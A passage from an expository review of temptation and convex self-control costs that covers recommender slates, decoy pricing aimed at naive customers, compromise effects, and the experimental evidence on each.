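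The proof first shows that recommending a slate is equivalent to recommending only its highest-scoring item. Every item has a fixed choice score, so that item is the only one the user might take. A strategy for many rounds then becomes a branching tree, where the platform recommends one item at each point and chooses the next based on whether the user took it.

Anwar and colleagues complete the proof by induction on the number of rounds. They assume that their rule is optimal for some number of rounds and consider a rival strategy for one more round. An optimal rival must follow their rule after its opening recommendation. They match the paths through the rival's tree with paths through their own. Some matched paths have the same items in a different order, with the same probability and total enrichment. On the others, their rule offers an item at least as good as the rival's opening one.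 The rival therefore cannot do better than their rule.

Treating a slate of recommendations as equivalent to its best item fails for the dieter. Suppose that no dessert is the outside option and that a delivery app can recommend the small dessert, the large one or both. If the app recommends only the small dessert, the dieter has none. If it recommends both, the dieter eats the small one, because the large dessert makes it harder to have nothing. This is an inference from the model with convex costs, and researchers have not observed it on a platform.

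In this example, the theorem's advice still works. Recommending either dessert alone leads the dieter to have none, which has a commitment utility of 4, while recommending both leads to a choice with a commitment utility of 2. More generally, in any single round where the platform knows the outside option, some single recommendation does at least as well as any slate, because dropping the other items can only reduce the temptation on the menu. If this makes the person switch between the two remaining options, she switches to the less tempting one, which must have the higher commitment utility.

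The advice can fail when the outside option is uncertain. Suppose a video platform has a lecture with the same utilities as no dessert (u = 4, v = 0) and a documentary with the same utilities as the small dessert (u = 2, v = 1). The user's outside option is equally likely to be a gambling site (u = −1, v = 2.5) or sitting idle (u = 0, v = 0). If φ(d) = d², the user makes the following choices, with the commitment utility of each in brackets.

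| Recommendation | Gambling site available | Only idleness available | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | Gambling (−1) | Lecture (4) | 1.5 |
| Documentary | Documentary (2) | Documentary (2) | 2 |
| Both | Documentary (2) | Lecture (4) | 3 |

The theorem's rule would recommend the documentary alone, but recommending both videos is better. The user needs the documentary as a compromise when the gambling site is available, because the lecture is too far from the strongest temptation, but she can manage the lecture when the site is unavailable. With linear costs, the same video would have the higher score in both situations, so offering both would have no advantage.

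The scoring formula that Anwar and colleagues use in practice has the same limitation. It allows for the chance that the user prefers her outside option, but it does not depend on the other recommendations, even though their simulated users saw 15 at a time. With convex costs, the chance that the user chooses an item would also depend on the most tempting of the other 14.

Anwar and colleagues warn that an extra recommendation can do unlimited harm if it is tempting enough for the user to take and bad enough for her once she has. In their model, the harm always involves the user consuming the extra item, so the platform has a record of it. If costs are convex, an item can also do harm when nobody consumes it, and a platform that judged items by what happened to the people who picked them would never find the cause of that harm.

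They also describe a conflict between helping users and learning about them. Platforms often recommend varied items to discover what people like, but a longer slate is more likely to include something that tempts users away from better choices. Choices from such slates also resemble the dieter's choices from the full menu, so showing more options to learn more about a person could give a linear-cost learner the kind of data it misreads.

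### Studies that change the range of sizes

Researchers have added and removed sizes in real and simulated restaurants, which is close to adding and removing a large dessert. In the most relevant study, the same people ordered from different menus. Sharpe, Staelin and Huber (2008), in *Using Extremeness Aversion to Fight Obesity*, asked 304 American adults to imagine a road trip and order meals at a series of fast-food restaurants. The menus offered different selections from five drink sizes, from 12 to 44 ounces.

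To check whether imagined orders resembled real ones, the researchers gave a similar task to 152 students, who returned about a week later to buy lunch from a local McDonald's. The shares of each drink size were very similar in the two settings, and the students drank about 83% of what they bought.

Of the adults who chose a 32-ounce drink when a 44-ounce one was available, 28% switched to 21 ounces when the 44-ounce drink was removed. The dieter does the same when the large dessert disappears, and a learner with fixed scores would not predict it. But some of this switching is ordinary inconsistency, since people who saw the same sizes and prices twice repeated their choice only 77% of the time. After adjusting for this, Sharpe and colleagues estimated that removing the 44-ounce drink reduced 32-ounce buyers' purchases by an average of 2.6 ounces, as much as if about a quarter of them had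 moved down one size. When the 44-ounce drink was added, 21-ounce buyers bought about one ounce more, but this increase was not statistically significant.

Removing the smallest drink also changed people's choices. Of 102 people who chose 16 ounces when a 12-ounce drink was available, 23% moved up to 21 ounces when it wasn't, and the adjusted average increase was 1.3 ounces. Convex self-control costs cannot explain this if larger drinks are more tempting, because only changes at the tempting end of a menu affect those costs. Sharpe and colleagues attribute the effects of changing either end of the menu to extremeness aversion, a dislike of choosing the smallest or largest option available.

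Sharpe and colleagues' estimates for individuals were less symmetrical, with about 80% of people averse to the largest size and nearly half averse to the smallest. Self-control could account for part of the effect at the large end, but the study can't show whether it does because the researchers did not measure temptation. They found that people who bought diet drinks responded to the changes much as everyone else did. This counts somewhat against self-control as the explanation, since someone ordering a diet drink presumably has less to resist.

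Field trials provide evidence from real sales, but they don't follow individual customers. Mantzari, Ventsel and colleagues (2024), in *Impact on wine sales of removing the largest serving size*, arranged for 21 pubs, bars and restaurants in England to stop selling their largest glass of wine for four weeks. The largest glass was 250 ml in 18 of them and 175 ml in the other three. They compared sales during those weeks with sales in the four weeks before and the four weeks after. The 20 premises that followed the instructions sold 7.6% less wine per day while the largest glass was unavailable (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 12.3%).

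This fall alone is not evidence for convex costs, because any model in which many buyers of the largest glass switched to a smaller one would predict it. A better test is whether customers who had been buying the medium glass moved down to the small one. The average daily volumes imply that the premises sold about three 175 ml glasses for every 125 ml glass, both with and without the largest size. Fixed scores with softmax noise would predict this stable ratio, but the ratio could also stay the same if former buyers of large glasses chose the medium one while some former buyers of medium glasses chose the small one. Mantzari and colleagues suggest more simply that sales fell because people tend to order a set number of glasses whatever the size.

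A trial with beer had a larger effect but is even less informative about compromise. In *Impact on beer sales of removing the pint serving size*, Mantzari, Hollands and colleagues (2024) had 13 premises replace the pint with two-thirds of a pint as their largest draught serving for four weeks. In the 12 that complied, beer sales fell by 9.7% and wine sales rose by 7.2%. The pint had accounted for about 80% of the volume of beer sold, so customers were hardly resisting it. Nine of the 13 premises had not previously sold two-thirds of a pint, so most customers had no middle size to choose while the pint was available. The volume sold in half-pints, the closest option to a restrained choice, barely changed.

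Mantzari, Ventsel and colleagues (2023), in *Impact on sales of adding a smaller serving size*, tested the reverse of removing the small dessert. They added two-thirds of a pint to menus that already had half-pints and pints, and found no significant change in the total volume of beer and cider sold across 12 premises. Convex costs would allow this result, because a new middle option can lead some people to consume more and others less. If the small dessert were added to a menu of none and large, the dieter would switch from none to small. But if the large dessert's temptation utility were 2.5, the dieter would switch from large to small. Total sales cannot distinguish a crowd in which increases and decreases in drinking cancel out from one in which the new size affected almost nobody's drinking.

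None of the three trials measured how tempting customers found each size. In their laboratory experiment on snacks, Huseynov and colleagues asked participants to rate how tempting each snack was on a nine-point scale after they had made their choices. For each additional point of difference in temptation between two snacks, people were about 5 percentage points less likely to choose the lower-calorie one. Calories predicted temptation poorly. An extra 100 calories of difference between two snacks went with only about 0.2 points of difference in rated temptation, and calories explained less than 1% of the variation in those differences. If serving sizes predict temptation no better, changing the sizes on a menu may reveal little about self-control unless researchers also ask people what tempts them. The experiment offered only two snacks at a time, so its data cannot show whether a third would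 have changed anyone's choice.

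## Sellers who add a tempting option that nobody buys

The pubs and restaurants in those trials changed their menus because researchers asked them to, but a seller who knew a customer's self-control costs could design a menu that makes her compromise. Masatlioglu and colleagues work out what that menu would contain. In their model, the seller first offers a contract, a list of products with prices, and the customer either signs it or walks away with a utility of zero. Later she picks one product from the list and pays its price. Neither side can back out once she has signed. Car rental works roughly like this, since people often book a basic car and hear about several upgrades when they collect it.

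The customer is naive. When she signs, she expects to pick the product with the highest commitment utility net of price, but when she chooses, she also bears the self-control cost φ, as the dieter does. The seller knows her u, v and φ, so it can predict what she will buy. Price lowers both utilities, so a product priced at p has a commitment utility of u − p and a temptation utility of v − p.

### Three kinds of contract

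Only three products on the seller's list matter: the one the customer will buy, the one she expects to buy and the most tempting one. If the seller dropped all the others, the customer would still sign the contract and face the same temptation later. One product may fill more than one of these roles, which gives three kinds of contract.

A commitment contract has a single product, priced at its commitment utility. The customer buys what she expected to buy and pays exactly what it is worth to her.

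An indulging contract offers a buyer two products. She expects to buy the bait, which makes signing look worthwhile. But she ends up buying the other, more tempting product at a price above its commitment utility because resisting it is too hard.

A compromising contract adds a decoy that is more tempting than both the bait and the product the customer ends up buying. She does not expect to buy the decoy when she signs, and she does not buy it later. The seller includes it to make the bait harder to choose, so that the customer settles for the product in between.

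Earlier research on naive customers concentrated on indulging contracts. In a 2019 note, Masatlioglu and colleagues show that if φ is strictly convex, the best compromising contract earns strictly more than any indulging or commitment contract. With linear costs, a decoy earns the seller nothing extra, and in their 2020 paper they call the success of indulging contracts in that case a knife-edge result. They also find in that paper that indulging contracts are never optimal under limited willpower, where resistance is free up to a fixed limit and impossible beyond it. The seller then offers a commitment contract if the limit is high enough to prevent exploitation, and a compromising contract otherwise.

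### A decoy priced to stay unsold

The 2019 note includes a simple convex cost made of two straight pieces. As an invented example, suppose each unit of temptation gap costs 0.5 up to a gap of 1, and 2 beyond that, so a gap of 1.5 costs 1.5 and a gap of 2.5 costs 3.5. Suppose also that a rental firm has a basic car (u = 10, v = 10), an upgrade (u = 9, v = 12) and a convertible with no room for the customer's luggage (u = 6, v = 12).

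Sold alone, the basic car goes for 10 and the upgrade for 9. If the firm lists both together, it can charge 10.5 for the upgrade. At that price, the upgrade has a commitment utility of −1.5 and a temptation utility of 1.5. The basic car at 10 has zero for both, but choosing it means resisting a temptation gap of 1.5, which lowers the customer's utility to −1.5. She is therefore indifferent between the two cars, and takes the upgrade if ties are broken in the seller's favor.

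Adding the convertible at 9.5 lets the firm raise the price of the upgrade to 11.

| Car | Price | u − price | v − price | Temptation gap | Self-control cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| Upgrade | 11 | −2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| Convertible | 9.5 | −3.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | −3.5 |

When she signs, the customer looks only at the u − price column. The basic car leaves her no worse off than walking away, so she signs and expects to drive it. At the desk, she is indifferent among all three cars, and the tie again goes to the upgrade. A real firm would cut the upgrade's price by a cent to avoid relying on the tie.

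At a price of 11, the upgrade is worse than the basic car by 2. If those were the only two cars, the customer would buy the basic car, because resisting the one unit of temptation has a self-control cost of only 0.5. With the convertible on the list, she already resists 1.5 units when she takes the upgrade, and resisting one more to take the basic car would add a self-control cost of 2. The convertible therefore reverses her choice when the upgrade is worse by between 0.5 and 2, and the firm has set its price at the top of that range. The firm could also charge 11 without the convertible if every unit of resistance had a self-control cost of 2.

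The decoy earns the firm 0.5 more per upgrade but lowers the customer's total by 2, from −1.5 to −3.5. The higher price accounts for 0.5 of that drop, and the effort of resisting the convertible accounts for the other 1.5. A consumption standard of welfare would count only the 0.5. The firm prefers selling the upgrade at 11 to selling the basic car at 10 as long as the upgrade costs less than 1 more to supply.

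### What a linear-cost learner infers from the sales

Suppose the firm drops the convertible and keeps the other prices the same. The basic car now totals −0.5 and the upgrade −2, so the customer switches back to the basic car. A linear-cost learner predicts no change because its choice scores are fixed. A firm that used this learner to decide which unsold products to drop would remove the convertible and lose its upgrade sales.

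The learner also has trouble fitting the original sale. Given the true u and v, the upgrade's choice score beats the basic car's only if κ is at least 2, and beats the convertible's only if κ is at most 1, so no κ makes the upgrade the top choice. The same thing happened with the dieter when the small dessert's commitment utility was 1.4, but here the firm's pricing guarantees it, whatever the numbers. The firm raises prices until the three cars are equally good for the customer, which puts the upgrade below the straight line between the other two, as the small dessert was.

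If the firm's records list only the cars customers expected to take and the cars they took, the contradiction disappears. The learner then estimates κ at 2 or more, at least four times this customer's self-control cost of refusing the upgrade when no convertible is offered.

A learner that has to infer u may make a worse mistake. Suppose its designers have set κ at 0.5, which is correct for small temptations. The upgrade's commitment utility must then be at least 10.5 for her to choose it over the basic car at these prices. The learner therefore infers that the upgrade is better for her than the basic car by at least 0.5, when it is worse by 1. A booking assistant that relied on this estimate would reserve the upgrade for her in advance whenever the two cars cost the same.

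### How much the result depends on its assumptions

A customer who foresaw her own behaviour would not sign this contract, because it leaves her worse off than walking away. The seller's best offer to her is the most efficient product, the one whose commitment utility most exceeds its production cost, at a price equal to that utility. Partial awareness may not protect a customer, though. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that under limited willpower, the seller's best contract is the same for anyone who overestimates her willpower at all. The seller prices the decoy so that the bait is only just out of reach, so even a slight overestimate makes the bait seem within reach.

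The seller also needs to know φ quite precisely. If the customer's steeper slope were 1.5 instead of 2, the basic car would have the highest total in the table and she would rent it. If the slope were 3, she would rent the convertible, and the firm would receive 9.5 for a car it did not intend to rent out. A firm with many customers could perhaps find good prices by trial and error, but one price list would suit only some of them.

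The model assumes that temptation falls one for one as price rises, which Masatlioglu and colleagues themselves call restrictive. The example depends heavily on this assumption. The convertible and the upgrade both have a temptation utility of 12 before prices, so the convertible is more tempting only because it is cheaper. If price had no effect on temptation, adding the convertible would change nothing, and the firm could charge 11.5 for the upgrade while offering only the basic car alongside it.

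The form of the self-control cost affects who gets exploited. With a fixed willpower limit and the same three cars, a customer whose limit is 3 or lower pays 12 for the upgrade, as much as someone with no willpower. At a limit of 4 she pays 11, and above 6 the firm cannot exploit her even if she is naive. With the two-piece cost, naivety always hurts her somewhat, because resisting even small temptations takes some effort.

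All of this is theory. Rental desks offer several upgrades, as the model predicts, but they would also do so if different customers wanted different cars.

### Later work on naive customers

Decoys can be profitable without any self-control cost. *Competition for Context-Sensitive Consumers* (Apffelstaedt and Mechtenberg, 2016) retells a popular story about a kitchenware shop whose $279 breadmaker sold poorly until the shop put a larger $429 model next to it. In the paper's model, the products on display change how much weight a shopper gives to quality or price. Competing shops attract her with one product, sold below cost, and use exactly one decoy to steer her to a more profitable one. This works only on shoppers who underestimate the effect of the display. *Screening with Frames* (Ostrizek and Shishkin, 2022) models a seller who can frame the same offers differently at different stages.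 This seller also uses decoys that nobody chooses, and can extract the entire surplus from naive buyers. An unsold decoy in a firm's catalogue is therefore weak evidence that its customers have convex costs.

Most of the other theory concerns two-option contracts, especially loans. A borrower with present bias, who gives extra weight to whatever is immediate, signs up expecting to repay early and then pays a penalty for repaying late. *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) shows that the resulting welfare loss vanishes as the contract gets longer. The customer keeps expecting to cut her spending in return for much more later, but she puts the cut off every period. Her spending is therefore smooth until the last period, which matters less the longer the contract is. The loss persists if firms do not know how present-biased she is, or if she can sign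 with several firms at once. If the firm has the bargaining power, the outcome still becomes efficient in the sense that nothing is wasted, but she ends up worse off than if she had never signed. A later *Corrigendum* by Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023) upholds the main result for any equilibrium but adds that an equilibrium may not exist.

Customers can face penalties of this sort without being naive. In Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, the borrower's patience varies at random and she sticks to her plans. Firms offer her the option of taking money early on worse terms even when she judges her own future patience correctly. In that case, a regulator who faced the same constraints as the firms could not make her better off. A learner that assumed everyone who paid such a penalty had made a mistake would be wrong about this borrower.

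Competition does not reliably protect naive customers either. *Procrastination and competition failure* (Andre, Heidhues and colleagues, 2026) models people who wrongly expect to switch provider soon. These people put off switching, and because they expect to leave, they also choose their first provider with too little care. Prices can then stay high even when the providers' products are perfect substitutes.

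These models take the number of naive customers as given. In *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (September 2026), Balzer and Young assume that customers can work out their own weaknesses with some time and thought. A customer does so if the loss she would avoid, which they call the depth of exploitation, outweighs the effort. A firm that exploits people more deeply therefore earns more from each naive customer but has fewer of them.

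Balzer and Young's policy examples use utilities that could describe a gym. Full attendance is worth 1 to the customer in the long run, has no appeal on the day and costs the gym 0.5 to provide. If naivety is fixed, a naive customer pays 1, never goes and loses 1. If instead the cost of seeing through the contract is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across customers, the gym's best contract has a naive customer pay 1 and get half the visits. She loses only 0.5, and half of all customers see through the contract. Balzer and Young prove that the chance of customers seeing through the contract can restrain a monopolist but never ends exploitation where it would otherwise exist.

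Well-meant policies can also backfire. If a financial education programme mainly helps people who could have protected themselves fairly easily anyway, those who remain naive are the least likely to respond to worse terms, so the firm may exploit them more deeply. Competition can do harm as well, because rival firms have to make their contracts look as attractive as possible to naive customers, even at the risk of alerting them.

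Customers in this model give in to temptation once they have signed, so a decoy would add nothing to the bait. If the same reasoning carried over to convex costs, the convertible would have a drawback for the rental firm, because it raises a naive customer's loss from 1.5 to 3.5 and so gives her a stronger reason to think about the contract before signing it.

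## Other reasons for choosing the middle option

A customer who rents the upgrade may have settled for it because the convertible tempted her, or she may simply have wanted a better car. Likewise, someone who eats the small dessert when all three options are available may be compromising with temptation or may just want a small dessert. A learner that gets the reason wrong will misjudge the person's values, even if it allows for convex self-control costs.

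### Taste and information

The person may like small desserts best. In that case, the learner that gives each option a single utility is right, and the person would still choose the small dessert if the large one were taken off the menu. The dieter whose self-control cost is φ(d) = d² would switch to no dessert.

A switch between the two evenings rules out a fixed taste, but a dieter with convex costs may not switch. If the small dessert's commitment utility were 3.5 instead of 2, skipping it would gain the dieter only 0.5 at a self-control cost of 1, so the dieter would eat it on both evenings. Having people order the day before would distinguish the dieter, who would order nothing, from the lover of small desserts, who would order one.

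A small dessert can also be part of a plan for the whole meal. In *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, Danzer and Zeidler (2024) studied 3,666 food choices in a college canteen. They found that diners balanced healthiness between food categories, and they found no inconsistency over time at the level of the whole meal. A learner that saw only the desserts could mistake this balancing for weak self-control.

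People may also use the menu to infer which option suits them. Birger Wernerfelt argued in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect* (1995) that shoppers often know how their tastes compare with other people's but not which product would suit them. Someone with average tastes can then sensibly pick the middle of the range. Emir Kamenica's *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008) shows how such inferences can be rational when firms design their product lines around what customers want.

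Suppose a diner wants a modest portion but doesn't know how big this restaurant's desserts are. When the small dessert is the only one on the menu, the diner skips it because it might be a full-sized portion. When the menu also has a large dessert, the small one looks modest, and the diner orders it. The diner's values are the same in both cases, but the second choice is better informed. A learner that inferred from the second choice that the diner prefers a small dessert to none would be right, though the same inference would be wrong about the dieter.

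The two explanations make different predictions if the waiter says that the large dessert has sold out. A diner who used the menu to judge the desserts' sizes still orders the small one, while a dieter who no longer has to resist the large one orders nothing. The test is imperfect because hearing about a large dessert might be enough to start a craving. Another test is to print each dessert's weight on the menu, which should remove the large dessert's effect on the choice if the diner was only guessing at sizes.

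### Avoiding extremes

Simonson proposed that people who are unsure how to weigh two attributes pick the option that is easiest to justify. Geoffroy de Clippel and Kfir Eliaz turn this explanation into a precise rule in *Reason-Based Choice* (2012), which treats the decision as a bargain between two rankings held by the same person. Each option gets two counts, one per ranking, of how many other options on the menu rank below it. Its score is the lower of the two counts, and the person chooses the option with the highest score.

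Suppose the two rankings are healthiness and pleasure. On the full menu, skipping dessert beats both other options on healthiness but neither on pleasure, so it scores 0. The large dessert also scores 0, for the opposite reason. The small dessert beats one option on each ranking, so it scores 1 and wins. If the only options are skipping dessert and the small dessert, each beats the other on one ranking, so they tie. The dieter with convex costs would instead strictly prefer to skip dessert.

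Someone who follows this rule cares about both health and pleasure but hasn't settled how much of one to give up for the other. Her choice of the middle option therefore doesn't show that she gave in to temptation or that she thinks small desserts are best. Her conflict doesn't depend on temptation at the table, so she would also choose the small dessert if she ordered from the full menu a day ahead, whereas the dieter would order nothing.

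Changes at the healthy end of the menu also separate the two explanations. Suppose the large dessert's temptation utility is 2.8 and the menu has only the two desserts. The dieter takes the large one, even if the restaurant adds the option of having none. Under de Clippel and Eliaz's rule, the dieter would choose the small dessert once that option is added. Sharpe and colleagues' drink buyers responded to changes of this kind.

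Simonson found large shifts toward the middle option among products that hardly tempt anyone, so we would not need self-control to explain a similar shift toward a middle dessert. The size of the effect may be quite different for food, though.

Pride is another possible motive. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, describe someone who will eat frozen yogurt in any case. She likes having ice cream on the menu because turning it down makes her feel virtuous, and dislikes having broccoli there because passing it over makes her feel guilty. She would want the restaurant to keep the large dessert, whereas a person with convex costs never wants to add a temptation that she won't take.

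### Self-control that weakens as temptation grows

The hardest rival to tell apart from convex costs is another theory of self-control. In *Menu-dependent self-control*, Noor and Takeoka suggest that a very tempting option can set off a craving that makes everything tempting on the menu harder to resist. If M is the highest temptation utility on menu A, the menu is worth

W(A) = max [u(a) − ψ(M)(M − v(a))],

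where ψ(M) is the cost of resisting one unit of temptation and rises with M. On any one menu ψ(M) is a fixed number, so costs are linear there and the person maximises u + ψ(M)v. Between menus the number changes, and the choice can reverse.

Suppose each unit costs the dieter 1 when the small dessert is the most tempting option and 2.2 when the large one is. The dieter then makes the same choice from every menu as under the quadratic cost:

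| Menu | Choice under both models | Menu value, φ(d) = d² | Menu value, menu-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, small | None | 3 | 3 |
| None, large | None | 0 | −0.4 |
| Small, large | Small | 1 | −0.2 |
| All three | Small | 1 | −0.2 |

The commitment utilities are the same in both models, but the linear-cost learner is more accurate in the menu-dependent one. If it saw only the full menu and estimated κ to be between 2 and 3, it would be right about that menu but wrong to use the same κ when the large dessert is absent.

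The menu values in the table can distinguish the models. Under the quadratic cost, a gap of 1 costs 1 on every menu. Under menu-dependent self-control, it costs 1 on the menu of none and small but 2.2 on the menu of small and large.

Choices alone can also distinguish the menu-dependent model from the quadratic cost model if the learner already knows u and v. When the small dessert's commitment utility is 1.4, the quadratic cost model can select it from the full menu. The menu-dependent model cannot, whatever the value of ψ(2), because it is linear within a menu and no linear weighting can select the dessert in this case.

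Noor and Takeoka point out that convex costs and menu-dependent self-control predict different attitudes to coin tosses. Suppose skipping dessert had a commitment utility of 3. Under the quadratic cost, no dessert and the large dessert would then each be worth −1. A coin toss between them has a commitment utility of 1 and leaves a gap of 1, so it is worth 0, and the dieter would rather toss the coin than choose. With menu-dependent self-control and a cost of 2 per unit, all three options are worth −1, so the dieter is indifferent. But a preference for the coin toss doesn't prove that costs are convex, because, as Dekel and colleagues suggest, a dieter may feel less guilty about an unhealthy dish if a lottery picked it.

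One well-known finding favours the menu-dependent model. Many people prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both decisions, the choice is whether to swap an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. If the safer money is the temptation, the gap is the same in both, and so is a convex cost that depends only on the gap, so the person should make the same choice each time.

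In the menu-dependent model, a sure million is far more tempting than an 11% chance of a million, so self-control is weaker in the first decision. Fudenberg and Levine's model can also explain the pattern, but only with a further assumption about people who are tempted to spend all their winnings at once but manage to save some. Other theories explain the pattern without temptation, so it is modest evidence about self-control.

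### Giving less when taking is possible

Noor and Takeoka also cite experiments on generosity. In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide money with a stranger who has no say. In List (2007), *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, both players received $5. The dictator received another $5 and could give any part of it to the other player. A second group of dictators had the added option of taking $1 from the other player.

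In List's data, the median gift was $1 in the first group and $0 in the second, and the means were $1.33 and $0.33. Noor and Takeoka report the medians as means. The effect is large by either measure, since 17 of 24 dictators gave something when they could not take, but only 16 of 46 did when they could.

Noor and Takeoka interpret the results as showing that people think they should share but feel tempted to be selfish. Leaving the money alone was the most selfish choice in the first group and a compromise in the second. About 29% of the first group left it alone. If List measured the average gift as a share of the $5 available, the averages imply that roughly ten people in the second group took the dollar and about 43% left the money alone. A theory of compromise predicts this rise, but the groups were small and each person saw only one menu.

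The results don't show which kind of self-control was at work, because convex costs could also produce them. Self-control may not explain them either. List thinks people infer from the menu which social norm applies. Giving nothing looks entirely selfish if a dictator can only give, but it looks decent if the dictator can also take. The diner who learns from the menu what counts as a modest portion makes a similar inference.

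Two further results suggest that norms matter. When dictators could take up to $5, only 5 of 50 gave anything. Another group had the same options, but both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour. Two thirds of those dictators neither gave nor took, and significantly fewer took than in the group with unearned money. A temptation that depended only on money would have been equally strong in both groups, because the sums available were the same. A self-control model could still fit these results if people thought it worse to take earned money, which is a difference in commitment utility.

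*On the interpretation of giving in dictator games when the recipient is a charity* replicates the fall in giving when people also have the option to take from an anonymous partner. But when the partner was a charity, people gave just as often with the option to take as without it, and the most common choice was to give everything. Extra money for oneself ought to tempt people whoever the recipient is, so this result shows that an option to take is not enough to make people compromise. It doesn't refute the self-control reading, because strong enough support for the charity could outweigh the temptation.

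### Temptation that comes and goes

A person may not know in advance what will tempt her or how strongly. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a dieter who feels no temptation half the time. The rest of the time she has linear self-control costs, with κ = 1 and these utilities:

| Option | Commitment utility (u) | Temptation utility (v) | Choice score when tempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 6 | 0 | 6 |
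| Frozen yogurt | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Ice cream | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Her ranking of menus looks like that of someone with convex costs. She prefers broccoli and yogurt (worth 5) to yogurt alone (worth 4), so she values the chance to eat broccoli. She also values yogurt as a fallback when ice cream is available, since adding yogurt to a menu of broccoli and ice cream raises its value from 3 to 4. (The published figure for the larger menu is 5, but the utilities give 4.) The linear model with a single, certain temptation, discussed earlier, cannot produce both preferences.

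At the table, though, she eats broccoli when she isn't tempted and yogurt when she is, whether or not ice cream is on the menu. If an observer saw her on one evening with each menu, there would be a one in four chance that she chose broccoli without ice cream on the menu and yogurt with it, as convex costs predict. But the opposite pattern would be just as likely. The observer would have to see her choose on repeated evenings to tell whether adding ice cream makes her choose yogurt more often.

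This test works for any person whose ranking of the options varies at random, including someone whose tastes change from day to day. Each evening, an added option either becomes her new choice or leaves the old one in place, so it can never make her choose yogurt more often. With convex costs, adding an option can raise the small dessert's share from zero to 100%. The test assumes that her moods are unrelated to the menus she faces.

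Her commitment utilities mean the same to a learner as before, but her yogurt choices are better evidence of how often she is tempted than of how much effort each unit of resistance takes. If the learner assumed that she was always equally tempted, it would have to treat the evenings when she chose broccoli as noise.

Facing several temptations at once does not by itself produce a reversal. In another of Dekel and colleagues' examples, a dieter has to resist cravings for both salt and sugar, and the two costs add up. Broccoli has a total score of 7, and chocolate cake and potato chips have 6 each. Those scores are the same on every menu, so she always chooses broccoli, although she is worse off with both snacks available than with only one.

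Dekel and colleagues recognise this limitation in their general model, which arises because the Independence axiom keeps each option's score fixed. Their counterexample is the switch from broccoli to frozen yogurt, which Fudenberg and Levine borrowed. They credit Jawwad Noor with the idea behind the example.

### The attribution problem

The last alternative explanation is a fixed limit on willpower. Someone at that limit can't choose the best option however much better it is than the middle one, so her choice isn't evidence of how large the difference is. Offering a reward for choosing the best option is a good test, because a large enough reward would change the choice of someone with convex self-control costs but not of someone at the limit of her willpower.

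Without such a test, convex costs and a willpower limit can be impossible to tell apart, because on any fixed, finite set of options convex costs can reproduce all the choices of a person with a willpower limit. Masatlioglu and colleagues relate this result to a warning by Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen that an analyst with limited data may attribute choices to the wrong model.

The rental-car customer with a willpower stock of 3 shows how this happens. The economy, mid-size and luxury cars have temptation utilities of 0, 2 and 4. Suppose their commitment utilities are 2, 1 and 0, and a convex cost replaces the willpower limit, at 0.1 per unit up to a gap of 3 and 10 per unit after that. A gap of 2 then costs 0.2, too little to affect any choice, and a gap of 4 costs 10.3, too much for any car to be worth it. The customer therefore makes the same choice from every menu as under the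 limit.

The convex cost can match the willpower limit here because no two of these cars differ in temptation by an amount just above 3. Suppose the firm adds a second economy car with a commitment utility of 2 and a temptation utility of 0.95. With the luxury car on offer, the temptation gap is 3.05, which exceeds the willpower limit, so the customer would still take the mid-size car. But the convex cost of that gap is only 0.8, so the convex model predicts that the customer would take the new car. An analyst who saw the customer take the mid-size car could fit the data again by making the cost steeper above 3. Any finite set of options has a smallest gap above the limit, so some cost curve is always steep enough.

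The problem runs in one direction only, since a fixed limit cannot reproduce every choice that convex costs produce. The four-option example of Masatlioglu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, separates the two models. With φ(d) = d² and all four options available, the figures are:

| Option | u | v | Self-control cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5.5 | 0 | 6.25 | −0.75 |
| y | 2.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
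| z | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| t | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The person chooses z from all four options, although she would choose x if only x and z were available, and y if only y and t were. If she had a willpower limit, she would need a stock of at least 2 to choose x over z. Choosing y from all four options takes only 1.5, so she would have enough willpower to choose y and would never choose z.

z breaks a principle that Masatlioglu and colleagues call Choice Betweenness, which requires the choice from two combined menus to be no better than the better of the two separate choices and no worse than the worse one. They prove that any nonlinear convex cost breaks this principle for some menus if the options cover every combination of u and v within a wide enough range. So the attribution problem comes from having too few kinds of option, and more records of the same few cars would not solve it.

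The same ambiguity arises even when self-control costs are linear. A person who resists some temptations with effort and maximises u + v at the table chooses exactly like someone who always gives in to temptation and whose temptation utility is u + v. An observer cannot tell from those choices which person is exerting self-control.

### What experiments have measured

*Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) provides the best evidence that resisting temptation has a cost. In a laboratory in New York, 120 people had to watch a number that changed every second and report it when prompted. They earned $2 for each of five correct answers. The temptation was a sensational true story by someone else in the room, which they could read during the task if they gave up payment for one prompt.

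Participants first ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, certain access, and a free choice during the task. Toussaert then gave half of them the free choice regardless of their ranking, and assigned the rest by a lottery that favoured the arrangements they had ranked higher. Toussaert could therefore observe people who had wanted the story removed but had to face it anyway.

The most common ranking, given by 43 people (36%), put no access first, free choice second and certain access last. People who expect to resist with effort rank menus this way. Twenty-five of the 43 would also pay a little money or work extra minutes to have the story removed. Reclassifying everyone by what they would pay lowers the share with this ranking to 23%. Only 2.5% of participants gave the ranking of someone who expects to give in.

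Of the 43, 27 got the free choice, and only one of them read the story, compared with 15 of the other 60 who had the choice. Neither a fixed willpower limit nor a taste for the middle option can explain why people would pay to avoid something they can resist. Occasional lapses could explain it, but then people who think a lapse is likely should pay more, and Toussaert found no such link. Those who were interested in the story offered an average of $0.20 to remove it, compared with $0.07 among those who weren't.

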